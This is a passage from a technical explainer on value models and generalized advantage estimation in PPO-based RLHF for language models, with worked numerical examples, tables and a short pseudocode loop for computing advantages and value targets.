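If there are no penalties, every reward before the last is zero, and a token's advantage is the amount by which it changes the value. When the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value is the probability that the response will turn out correct. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, use Bayes' rule to derive how one token changes this probability:

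$$\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1 - V(s_{t+1})} = \frac{V(s_t)}{1 - V(s_t)} \times \frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, \text{correct})}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, \text{wrong})}.$$

Suppose a prefix has a value of 0.5, and the policy writes "Wait" next in 10 per cent of the completions that are correct and 5 per cent of those that are wrong. Writing "Wait" doubles the odds of success from 1:1 to 2:1. The value rises to 0.67, so the token has an advantage of 0.17. A token that is equally common in correct and wrong completions of the same prefix has an advantage of zero, however often it appears in good answers.

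### When the better token changes

Because the value depends on the policy, the best choice at a prefix can change while the reward model stays the same. Suppose a response consists of a first token, A or B, and an ending, with no penalties. After A, the policy has a 0.25 probability of writing an ending that scores 4 and otherwise writes one that scores 0, so the value is $0.25 \times 4 = 1$. After B, every ending scores 2, so the value is 2. If the policy picks each token half the time, the value of the prompt is 1.5. A then has an advantage of −0.5 and B has one of +0.5, so training makes A less likely.

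At the same time, training improves what the policy does after A. The value after A is 1, so the good ending has an advantage of 3 and the bad one an advantage of −1. If training raises the probability of the good ending to 0.75, the value after A rises to 3. If the policy still picks A and B equally often, the value of the prompt is then 2.5, and the advantages have swapped to +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

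| | Good ending after A: probability 0.25 | Good ending after A: probability 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the three complete responses | 4, 0 and 2 | 4, 0 and 2 |
| Value after A | 1 | 3 |
| Value after B | 2 | 2 |
| Better first token | B | A |

A becomes the better choice once the probability of the good ending after it passes one half. If training makes A rare before then, the policy samples few endings after A, and that probability may never pass one half.

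The value of an unfinished response therefore depends on how the policy is likely to finish it, not just on the quality of the text so far. In the shirt problem, where a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, the prefix "To undo a 20% discount, add" has a value of −1 for a policy that always carries on with the mistake, but 0.8 for one that notices and corrects it nine times in ten. Conversely, a flawless start to a proof has a low value if the policy can't finish the proof.

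### The two models compared

| | Reward model | Value model |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How good is this finished response? | How much reward will the rest of this response earn on average? |
| Input | The prompt and the whole response | The prompt and the tokens so far |
| Training data | People's choices between pairs of responses | Responses that the policy writes during reinforcement learning |
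| Target | A higher score for the preferred response | The return from each prefix |
| Depends on the current policy? | No | Yes |
| Includes future penalties? | No | Yes, if the penalties are part of the reward |
| Updated | Before reinforcement learning, then normally frozen | After each batch of responses |

The row on penalties depends on the algorithm. In classic RLHF, the value is the expected score minus the expected penalties on the remaining tokens. If $\beta = 0.05$ and the log-ratios of the remaining tokens sum to 10 on average, the value is 0.5 points below the expected score. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares AI-generated preference labels with human ones, instead puts the penalty in the loss. The return from every prefix is then the score alone, so the value function predicts only the score.

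An ordinary reward model can't simply be used as the value model, because its outputs before the end token are untrained. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, took pairs of responses from a preference dataset and compared reward models' outputs halfway through each response. Seven ordinary reward models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, scored the better response higher 48 to 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. On the complete responses, they did so 84 to 94 per cent of the time.

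The first halves did contain useful information. Nikulkov trained another set of reward models on the same data and added two terms to the loss. One pulls the output at every earlier token towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the output at the next token. These models were right 58 to 89 per cent of the time halfway through, and their accuracy on complete responses hardly changed. When one of them was given a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, its output dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the later numbers, which were correct. The ordinary model's outputs for the same list were mostly noise.

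The extra training makes each output a value, meaning an estimate of the final score given the text so far. But the estimate is based on how whoever wrote the responses in the dataset would continue the text, and the policy may continue it differently.

The same is true of what Lambert calls an outcome reward model. It predicts at every token whether the response will end in a correct answer, and is trained with each token labelled with the final result. A value model has the same targets if responses score 1 or 0 and there are no penalties. But an outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled responses, so it estimates how often the model that wrote them succeeds. A value model learns from the current policy's responses, and its targets change as the policy improves.

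### The end of the response

After the last token, the reward model's output is the score, but the value of the same finished text is zero. This is a convention that follows from the definition of value as reward still to come: the program has already credited the score to the last token as part of $r_T$, and nothing remains to be earned. At the last step,

$$Q(s_T, a_T) = r_T + V(s_{T+1}) = (R - \beta \ell_T) + 0.$$

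If a program also used the score as the value of the finished text, it would count the score twice, and an ending that scored 4 would appear to be worth 8.

Just before the last token, the value is usually close to the score $R$, because little is left to decide except whether to stop. At the last step, the value falls from about $R$ to zero, but the reward of $R$ nearly cancels this drop. The end token therefore normally has an advantage near zero, even though the whole score is assigned to it.

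The network's output at a token depends on that token and everything before it. The value model's estimate of $V(s_t)$ mustn't depend on the token chosen at step $t$, so the program reads it one position earlier. For the first step, that position is the prompt's last token. Training therefore never needs the value model's output at the end token, the only position where an ordinary reward model's output is meaningful.

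If the program penalizes responses that reach the length limit, Lambert's example code treats them as finished, so no later reward counts towards their return.

### Learning from one result per response

The value model learns by regression, which means adjusting its predictions towards observed numbers. For a batch of $N$ responses, where response $n$ has $T_n$ tokens, Wang and colleagues write the standard loss as

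$$L(\psi) = \frac{1}{\sum_n T_n} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T_n} \Big(V_\psi\big(s_t^{(n)}\big) - G_t^{(n)}\Big)^2,$$

where $\psi$ stands for the value model's parameters. The returns are fixed numbers that the program has already calculated from the rewards.

Squaring the error trains the value model to predict the mean result, because the mean is the number with the smallest average squared distance from a set of results. In the two-token example, the policy at first earns 4 a quarter of the time after A and 0 otherwise. Predicting the mean, 1, gives an average squared error of 3, while predicting either 0 or 2 gives 4. If the loss used the absolute error instead, the value model would learn to predict the median, which is 0 despite the one-in-four chance of earning 4.

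Even the correct prediction leaves an average squared error of 3 after A, because the result is still uncertain at that point, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to whether the value model is accurate. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, the documentation for a current training library, lists explained variance as another measure that the library logs alongside the loss. Explained variance is the share of the variation in returns that the predictions account for, and the documentation describes values near 1 as a sign of accurate predictions. But a low value can also mean that the outcome is still uncertain. Just after the first token in the example, when the policy picks A and B equally often, a perfect value model would explain only 14 per cent of the variance.

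With no penalties, all the returns in a response equal the score, so the loss pulls the value model's predictions at every prefix towards the same number. The true values of those prefixes can be very different. Wang and colleagues estimated some of these values by sampling many continuations from each prefix. In one response to a mathematics problem, the policy wrote a correct step and then the false statement "The only solution is x=0". The estimated probability of success was 0.992 lower after the false statement than after the correct step. The response almost certainly scored 0, so the target was 0 even after the correct step, when the policy would nearly always have succeeded from there.

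Penalties make the targets differ slightly between tokens. If a response incurs a total penalty of one point, spread evenly over its tokens, the target rises by about one point from the first token to the last. This rise does not show which step contained a mistake.

The value model can learn different values for the prefixes of one response only by combining evidence from many responses. In NVIDIA's example settings, each batch has 32 prompts with 16 responses to each. The value model is trained on 16 results for each prompt, and its best prediction for the prompt alone is their average. But the responses soon diverge, so a prefix of several hundred tokens will usually appear in only one response and have only one result. The policy is unlikely ever to generate that prefix again.

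The value model must therefore generalize between prefixes that are similar in ways relevant to the return. Changing its parameters to lower the prediction for one prefix also lowers it for others with a similar internal representation. If responses usually fail after claiming without proof that a solution is unique, the network can learn to predict a low return after such claims. Predictions before the claim should stay higher, because those prefixes resemble the beginnings of many responses that succeeded. However, the loss does not guarantee that the network will learn to detect the claim. It could reduce the error almost as well by recognizing which prompts are hard and predicting the same value throughout each response. A later section covers how accurate trained value models are in practice.

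Many programs use a target that replaces part of the observed return with the value model's predictions for later prefixes. The targets then differ within a response, but they also depend on how accurate those predictions are.

The NVIDIA library can also limit how far a prediction moves while training on one batch. Let $V_{\text{old}}$ be the value model's prediction when the policy wrote the batch, and let $V_{\text{clip}}$ be the current prediction held within $\epsilon_v$ of it. The loss for one prefix is then

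$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max\big((V_\psi - G_t)^2,\ (V_{\text{clip}} - G_t)^2\big).$$

Suppose the old prediction was 0, the target is 1 and $\epsilon_v$ is 0.2. Once the prediction passes 0.2, the second term is larger and no longer changes with the prediction, so training stops raising it. If the prediction has moved in the wrong direction, the first term is larger and the full correction applies. This limit resembles PPO's limit on the policy, but it is in the same units as the score. NVIDIA's example rescales scores to lie between −1 and 1, so 0.2 is a tenth of the range. For a learned reward model whose scores vary by several points, the same setting would make the value model adjust much more slowly.

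In the same library, the value model trains on each batch before the policy does. This order doesn't affect that batch's advantages, because the program has already calculated them from the value model's earlier predictions. The library can also train only the value model for the first few steps, so that its predictions are reasonable before they influence the policy.

### Similar networks with separate parameters

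Reward models and value models look alike because both are language models with a small layer that outputs a single number. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model in which this layer replaces the one that would give a number to every token in the vocabulary. NVIDIA's value model also has a single output. Besta and colleagues count just one parameter in the new layer for each number in the network's internal representation.

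The network's structure also suits the value model's task because each output depends only on the tokens up to that position, and Nikulkov points out that these are exactly the tokens on which the expected return should depend. Since the reward model has a similar structure, developers can copy its parameters into the value model at the start of training, though the two then learn different things.

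The value model can instead be an extra output on the policy network, as in Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiments. This saves a lot of memory. Stiennon and colleagues compared the two arrangements on summarization and found that the policy earned clearly more reward when the value model had its own network.

Updates to the value function can do the most damage early in training, when a new output layer still makes large errors, particularly if the average score is far from zero. The gradient of a squared error grows with the error, and in a shared network it changes layers that the policy also uses to generate text. The value loss has no term that preserves the quality of that text.

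A compromise is to let the value output read the policy's internal representation but stop the value loss from changing it. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) tested this on control tasks without language. Performance collapsed when both losses updated a shared network, but was similar to that of separate networks when only the policy's loss did. *ADAPT* (2026) uses the same compromise in a navigation model that takes in sound and depth measurements, because a second copy of the network that processes them would need substantial extra computing resources. The drawback is that the value output can use only the information in the policy's representation. These systems differ greatly from a language model that writes long answers, so the comparison by Stiennon and colleagues is more relevant to RLHF, although it involved only short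 summaries.

According to Besta and colleagues, a separate value model doubles the computation in the training stage. NVIDIA's library uses a value model with the same architecture as the policy and moves it out of GPU memory when it isn't in use. The value model can be smaller than the policy, as it was for the largest InstructGPT models.

Nikulkov saves memory differently, by using one network as both the reward model and the value model. The output at the end token is the score, and the outputs at earlier tokens are the values. In his PPO experiments, this reduced peak memory use by 27 per cent and the time per training step by 19 per cent, and the resulting language model was as good as one trained with separate networks. The method worked even when the combined network stayed frozen throughout training.

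That result is surprising given the two-token example, where a frozen value model would still predict 1 after A when the true value had risen to 3. Nikulkov acknowledges that the correct predictions change with the policy. However, he found that when the responses came from a different source than the training data, accuracy fell no more halfway through a response than at the end. His experiments used a learned reward model and general instruction-following prompts. Frozen values may be adequate there because the policy's ability to complete a given start changes little during training. They would probably be less adequate on difficult mathematics, where training can turn a start that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

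## From the final score to an advantage for each token

Once a response has been scored, the program has a reward for every token and a predicted return for every prefix. If the predictions were exact, each token's advantage would be $r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. Trained value models are not exact, so most programs combine the same numbers in a way that can give less weight to the predictions and more to the rewards the response received. The usual method is generalized advantage estimation (GAE). In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), Schulman, Moritz and colleagues used it to teach simulated robots to walk. They credit the formula to work from the 1990s.

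### The temporal-difference residual

Write $\hat V$ for the value model's predictions, to distinguish them from the true values $V$. The temporal-difference (TD) residual of a token is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t), \qquad \hat V(s_{T+1}) = 0.$$

Before the policy samples the token, the value model predicts a return of $\hat V(s_t)$. Afterwards, the estimated return is $r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1})$, the reward for the token plus the value model's prediction for the rest of the response. The residual is this new estimate minus the old one. If the value model is exact, the residual is the token's advantage.

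Take a response of three tokens with a score of 1.0 and $\beta = 0.1$:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio $\ell_t$ | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Penalty or bonus, $-\beta\ell_t$ | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| Score | | | 1.00 |
| Reward $r_t$ | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Predicted value before the token | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Predicted value after the token | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Residual $\delta_t$ | −0.25 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

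The first token incurred a penalty of 0.05 and lowered the predicted return from 0.50 to 0.30, so its residual is −0.25. The second token raised the predicted return by 0.40 and received a small bonus. The third token received a reward of 0.90, when the value model had predicted a return of 0.70.

### A weighted sum of residuals

The first token's residual depends heavily on the prediction of 0.30. If that prediction is too low, the token gets blame that it doesn't deserve. The second residual contains the same prediction with the opposite sign, so adding the two residuals removes it and leaves the second token's reward and the prediction of 0.70 in its place. Adding the third residual removes the 0.70 as well. GAE adds up all the residuals from the current token to the end, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ at each step:

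$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots + \lambda^{T-t}\delta_T.$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$, the first token's advantage is $-0.25 + 0.95 \times 0.42 + 0.9025 \times 0.20$, or about 0.33. The table gives the advantages of all three tokens at three values of $\lambda$.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
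| $\lambda = 0$ | −0.25 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

The last token has the same advantage in every row because no residuals come after it. The first token's advantage changes sign at a $\lambda$ of about 0.48. So with the same response, score and value model, the choice of $\lambda$ can determine whether the first token becomes more or less likely.

At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses the value model's low prediction of the return after the first token, while at $\lambda = 1$ it uses the actual return, which was high. Either estimate can be right, and a single response isn't enough to tell which. If the predictions are exact, the first token was a poor choice. The policy would have earned about 0.30 on average from there, and this response did better because its second and third tokens were better than average. But if the true value after the first token was 0.80, its advantage was $-0.05 + 0.80 - 0.50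 = 0.25$, and the negative residual came from the value model's error.

Schulman and colleagues explain the weights by first supposing that the value model is exact. Each later residual would then be the advantage of a later token, and advantages average to zero over the policy's choices. The later residuals would therefore add only noise to the first token's advantage estimate, and a smaller $\lambda$ would remove more of it. When the value model is inexact, the later residuals also contain corrections to earlier predictions, and shrinking the residuals loses part of those corrections.

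In the general formula, the weights are powers of $\gamma\lambda$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, but Schulman and colleagues point out that $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ have different effects. Setting $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks distant rewards, which distorts the gradient even if the value model is perfect. Setting $\lambda$ below 1 distorts the gradient only if the value model is wrong, because accurate predictions already include the distant rewards at full size.

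### A mixture of short and long estimates

Another way to arrive at the same formula is to start from estimates that look different distances ahead. An estimate that looks $k$ steps ahead adds up $k$ actual rewards and uses a prediction for everything after them:

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = r_t + \dots + r_{t+k-1} + \hat V(s_{t+k}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

The $k$-step estimate equals the sum of the first $k$ residuals, because each prediction in between is added once and subtracted once. For the first token in the example, the one-step estimate is −0.25, the two-step estimate is $-0.05 + 0.02 + 0.70 - 0.50 = 0.17$, and the three-step estimate, which reaches the end of the response, is 0.37.

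GAE is a weighted average of these estimates. Schulman and colleagues write it for an episode of unlimited length, and *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) gives the version for a response that ends. With $n$ tokens from step $t$ to the end, it is

$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{n-1}\hat A_t^{(n)} + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k<n} \lambda^{k-1}\hat A_t^{(k)}.$$

The longest estimate, which contains no predictions except the one subtracted, gets the remaining weight, so the weights sum to one. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the three estimates for the first token have weights of 5, 4.75 and 90.25 per cent, and their weighted average is again 0.33.

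The two formulas agree in general because they give each residual the same weight. The residual $l$ steps ahead is part of every estimate that looks more than $l$ steps ahead, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$, which is the residual's weight in the sum of residuals.

### When $\lambda$ is 1

At $\lambda = 1$ every residual counts in full, and all the predictions after the first one cancel:

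$$\begin{aligned}\hat A_t &= \big(r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)\big) + \big(r_{t+1} + \hat V(s_{t+2}) - \hat V(s_{t+1})\big) + \dots + \big(r_T + 0 - \hat V(s_T)\big)\\ &= G_t - \hat V(s_t).\end{aligned}$$

This is a telescoping sum. In the example, the returns from the three tokens are 0.87, 0.92 and 0.90. Subtracting the predictions of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.70 gives 0.37, 0.62 and 0.20, as in the table. Ivison and colleagues write the advantage in this form for their RLHF experiments with learned reward models. The remaining prediction is only a baseline, and errors in it do not change the average gradient. The proof is in the next section.

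If there are no penalties, $G_t$ is the score $R$ for every token, and the advantage is $R - \hat V(s_t)$. Any difference between two tokens' advantages then comes from the value model. For neighbouring tokens,

$$\hat A_t - \hat A_{t+1} = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

Wang and colleagues note that this holds only at $\lambda = 1$. When $\lambda$ is lower, the difference also depends on the later token's advantage.

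The shirt problem shows how much this matters. The value was 0.2 just before the policy wrote "add" and −1 after it, and the response went on to score −1. The table compares an accurate value model with one that misses the mistake and predicts 0.2 for every prefix from "add" onward.

| Predictions | $\lambda$ | "add" | Tokens in between | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
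| Correct | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 throughout | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 0.2 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |

With correct predictions, $\lambda$ makes no difference here, because the policy's choices after "add" no longer affect the result. With flat predictions and $\lambda = 1$, every token gets the same negative advantage, including those that correctly state that twenty per cent of $40 is $8. Using a single baseline of 0.2 for the whole response, with no value model, would give the same result. With flat predictions and $\lambda = 0$, only the last token gets a negative advantage.

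With the flat predictions and an intermediate $\lambda$, advantages differ from token to token, but only according to each token's distance from the end of the response. If "add" is 30 tokens before the end and $\lambda = 0.95$, its advantage is $-1.2 \times 0.95^{30}$, or about −0.26, while the harmless tokens near the end have advantages close to −1.2. Advantages can therefore vary within a response even when the value model has not located a mistake.

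### One backward pass

Calculating each sum separately would repeat a lot of work. The advantage at one token is its own residual plus $\lambda$ times the advantage at the next token, so a program can start at the end and work back:

```
next_value = 0
next_advantage = 0

for t = T, T-1, ..., 1:
    residual     = reward[t] + next_value - value[t]
    advantage[t] = residual + lambda * next_advantage
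    target[t]    = advantage[t] + value[t]

    next_value     = value[t]
    next_advantage = advantage[t]
```

In the three-token example with $\lambda = 0.95$, the loop first computes an advantage of 0.20 for token 3. For token 2, it adds $0.95 \times 0.20$ to the residual of 0.42, which gives 0.61. For token 1, it adds $0.95 \times 0.61$ to the residual of −0.25, which gives 0.33.

The same pass produces the numbers that the value model will learn to predict. Since the advantage is an estimate of the return minus the old prediction, adding the old prediction back gives an estimate of the return. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, describes this as a better estimate than the value model's current one, because it contains some of the rewards that the response really received. The targets in the example are:

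| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prediction | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Target at $\lambda = 1$ | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Target at $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Target at $\lambda = 0$ | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the targets are the returns. At $\lambda = 0$ each target is the token's reward plus the value model's prediction for the next prefix, so the model learns partly from its own output, which is called bootstrapping. For the first prefix, one setting gives a target above the prediction of 0.50 and the other gives a target below it.

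The program has to calculate the advantages before the value model trains on the batch. Schulman and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the value model trains first and fits the batch so closely that every residual is zero. The advantages would then all be zero too, and the policy would learn nothing from the batch.

The loop is short but easy to get wrong. Lambert lists a common bug in which the program puts the score on the last filler token after a short response instead of on the last token the policy wrote. Training runs without an error message, but the policy learns the wrong thing. In conversations with several turns, the policy did not write some of the tokens in the middle. NVIDIA's library carries the loop's running values past these tokens unchanged, so that the tokens don't create residuals of their own. If a program cuts off a response that shouldn't be treated as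 finished, Shen and colleagues start the loop from the value model's prediction at the cut-off point instead of from zero.

Many programs then rescale the advantages to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the batch. According to Lambert, a batch with unusually high or low rewards could otherwise produce an outsized update. Rescaling can change the sign of an advantage. At $\lambda = 1$, all three tokens in the example have positive advantages, because the response did better than predicted from every prefix. If the batch contained only these tokens, subtracting the mean of about 0.40 would make the first and third advantages negative. In a batch of many thousands of tokens, the mean should be close to zero when the predictions are about right on average, so the shift is usually much smaller.

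### How the score reaches early tokens

The score is part of only one reward, the last, but it can affect the advantage of an early token in two ways. Ignoring penalties, the mixture formula becomes

$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{T-t} R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{k-1}\,\hat V(s_{t+k}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

The first term passes this response's score directly to the token. The second contains no information from that score, but earlier scores affect it indirectly because it uses predictions from a value model trained on them. At $\lambda = 1$, the direct term has all the weight. At $\lambda = 0.95$, it has about 60 per cent of the weight for a token 10 steps before the last one and 0.6 per cent for a token 100 steps before it. At $\lambda = 0$, only the last token receives the score directly.

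To follow the indirect route on its own, suppose that a response has three tokens and that only the first involves a choice. The policy writes X or Y with equal probability, and the other two tokens are always the same. Responses that begin with X score 1 and those that begin with Y score 0. The true advantages of the first token are therefore 0.5 for X and −0.5 for Y. The value model initially predicts 0 everywhere, $\lambda$ is 0 for both advantages and targets, and after each round the value model's predictions match the average of their targets exactly. If the policy's probabilities stay the same, the advantages of the three tokens develop like this:

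| Round | Response beginning with X | Response beginning with Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0, 0 | −0.5, 0, 0 |

In the first round, all the credit goes to the last token, even though there was no choice to make there. The value model then learns to predict 1 just before that token, so in the second round the credit moves one token earlier. It reaches the first token only in the third round. By the fourth, the value model has learned to predict 0.5 for the prompt, and the advantages are correct. With $\lambda = 1$, X would have an advantage of 1 and Y an advantage of 0 in the first round, but every later token would have the same advantage as the X or Y before it.

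At this speed, the score would take 500 rounds to travel back through a 500-token response, which is as many rounds as InstructGPT's whole training run had. A real value model could be slower, because each update moves its predictions only part of the way to their targets. It could also be faster, because raising the prediction for one prefix raises it for similar ones.

The indirect route is much faster if the value model's targets are full returns, even when the policy's advantages use a lower $\lambda$. In the X and Y example, the value model would then learn the correct values of all the prefixes from the first round, and the advantages would be right in the second. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control* mainly used full returns as targets. It also tested targets with the same $\lambda$ as the advantages and found no difference in performance, but its robots received rewards throughout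 an episode, so information didn't have to travel back from a single final score.

Language-model projects often make the same choice. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) describes PPO for a reasoning model with $\lambda = 0.95$ for the advantages and full returns as the value targets. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule to check mathematical answers and trains the value model to predict the final score from every prefix. NVIDIA's library has separate $\lambda$ settings for the advantages and the value targets. This option matters most for the long responses discussed in a later section.

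### Bias and variance

An estimate has high variance if it changes a lot from one sample to the next, and it is biased if its average stays wrong no matter how many samples are taken. Lowering $\lambda$ usually reduces the variance, but errors in the value model then bias the estimate.

Suppose the policy goes on to succeed half the time whatever token it writes at a certain point, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The true value is 0.5 before and after the token, so the token's advantage is zero. With an accurate value model, the estimated advantage at $\lambda = 1$ is +0.5 or −0.5, depending on whether the response succeeds. These estimates average out slowly, and over 100 independent cases their average would still typically be about 0.05 away from zero. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is exactly zero every time.

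Now suppose the value model predicts 0.7 after the token instead of 0.5. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is +0.2 in every response, so averaging over more responses won't correct it. Training will keep making a useless token more likely until the value model improves. At $\lambda = 1$, the wrong prediction cancels out. At $\lambda = 0.95$, an error at this one prefix adds only $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$, but if the value model keeps predicting 0.2 too high for the next hundred tokens, these errors add up to nearly the full 0.2. A $\lambda$ of 0.95 therefore reduces the effect of brief errors much more than that of persistent ones.

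Schulman and colleagues consider bias more serious than variance, because more samples can reduce variance, but a biased gradient may lead to a poor policy however many samples there are. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains language models for conversations, derives the unbiased gradient at $\lambda = 1$, but only for the plain policy gradient with responses from the current policy. It notes that this doesn't establish the same result for PPO's clipped objective.

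In the robotics experiments, intermediate values of $\lambda$ did best. For balancing a pole on a moving cart, results averaged over 21 runs were best with $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a two-legged robot learning to walk, the best range was 0.96 to 0.99. When the robot had to stand up from the ground, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well. Setting $\lambda = 0$ caused too much bias and performed poorly.

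Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models, and NVIDIA's library uses it too. The experiments with walking robots are weak support for this choice, because the robots were rewarded for their speed every hundredth of a second, so even a short sum of residuals contained plenty of real reward. In a language model's response, all the rewards before the last token are penalties or bonuses, so a short sum contains almost no information about the score except the value model's predictions.

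*Le Critique* (2026) suggests that the best $\lambda$ for long responses can be much closer to 1, so a search that tries only 0.95 and 1 can miss it. The paper compared $\lambda = 1$ with 0.999888 on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles with automatically checked answers. At 0.999888, the direct route keeps about 40 per cent of the weight at the first token of an 8,192-token response. This lower value gave the policy significantly higher rewards, averaged over two runs.

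## What errors in the reward model and in the value model do to training

If three conditions hold, an error in the value model makes the policy's updates noisier without changing their average. An error in the reward model changes what training maximizes, so generating more responses doesn't correct the error.

### Why a wrong baseline cancels out

The conditions are that the baseline does not depend on the token chosen at that step, that the program uses the full sampled return ($\lambda = 1$), and that the current policy wrote the responses. The advantage estimate is then $G_t - b(s_t)$, where $b(s_t)$ is the value model's prediction or any other number that depends only on the prefix. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, gives the proof in one line. Write $\pi_a$ for the probability that the policy gives to token $a$ at a given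 prefix. The baseline's average contribution to the gradient there is

$$\sum_a \pi_a\, b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_a = b(s_t)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_a = b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_a = b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The baseline can move outside the sum because it is the same for every token in the sum. The weights are the current policy's probabilities because the current policy did the sampling. With the full return, the value model's predictions appear only in $b(s_t)$. The proof holds even if the baseline is inaccurate. Schulman and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which the baseline can depend on anything sampled before the token.

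Suppose the policy chooses between two equally likely tokens, X and Y, which lead to returns of 1 and 0. The policy network gives each token a logit, a number it converts into a probability. A small increase in X's logit raises X's log-probability by half that increase and lowers Y's by the same amount. With a baseline $b$, each sample therefore contributes $0.5(1-b)$ to the gradient on X's logit if the policy chose X, and $-0.5(0-b)$ if it chose Y.

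| Baseline | Contribution when the policy writes X | Contribution when it writes Y | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 5.0625 |

With a baseline of 5, sampling the better token makes it less likely. Sampling the worse token makes the better one more likely by a slightly larger amount, so the average gradient is still correct. But because of the noise, it takes about 324 samples for the average gradient to reach twice its standard error, compared with 4 for a baseline of 0. A poor value model can therefore ruin a training run of limited length even when it doesn't bias the gradient.

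Using the true value, 0.5, as the baseline removes all the noise here because the two tokens are equally likely, but the true value isn't always the best baseline. If the policy wrote X 90 per cent of the time, the true value would be 0.9, but a baseline of 0.1 would give zero variance, and a baseline of 0.9 would give 64 times as much variance as a baseline of 0. Schulman and colleagues claim only that using the true advantage gives "almost the lowest possible variance", and even that is a rule of thumb.

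### When $\lambda$ is below 1

Lowering $\lambda$ brings in the value model's predictions for later prefixes, and those prefixes contain the chosen token. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, separate the two kinds of error. Let $e(s) = \hat V(s) - V(s)$ be the value model's error at a prefix. With no discounting, the error in the GAE advantage, averaged over the ways the response might continue, is the average of

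$$-e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}e(s_{t+k}).$$

The first term is a baseline error, so it cancels in the policy gradient, but the errors in the sum generally don't. Their weights add up to $1-\lambda^{T-t}$, which is zero when $\lambda = 1$ but close to 1 early in a long response when $\lambda = 0.95$.

In the example, suppose the value model predicts 0.2 after X and 0.6 after Y, when the true values are 1 and 0. With $\lambda = 0$, the average gradient on X's logit is $0.25 \times (0.2 - 0.6) = -0.1$, whatever the baseline. Training therefore makes X, the better token, less likely, and does so more consistently with more samples. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the average gradient is also negative if the value model makes the same error at every later prefix and the response continues for at least 25 more tokens.

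The value model's errors matter to the extent that they differ between possible next tokens. If it predicted 3 points too much after each of two tokens, the excess would act as a baseline and cancel. The end-of-response token is an exception because the program sets the value after it to zero. A value model that underestimates every unfinished response by the same amount therefore makes stopping look better relative to continuing.

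*To Critic Or Not To Critic* describes how this bias limits the benefit of larger batches. It measures the cosine similarity between an estimated gradient and the true one, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected similarity is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where $c$ is the similarity between the estimator's average and the true gradient, and $\nu$ measures its noise. Suppose bootstrapping gives $c = 0.7$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$, and an unbiased estimator has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4{,}000$. With 100 responses, the similarities are 0.21 and 0.16, so the biased estimator is better. With 10,000 they are 0.67 and 0.85, and the biased estimator can never exceed 0.7.

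These numbers are invented, but the paper measured the same trade-off on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using about two million episodes to compute a reference gradient. On average, every estimator that bootstrapped from a value model matched the reference direction less accurately than an estimator with no value model. The bootstrapped estimators were less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons, and those that bootstrapped most heavily became less accurate during training. None of these measurements used a language model.

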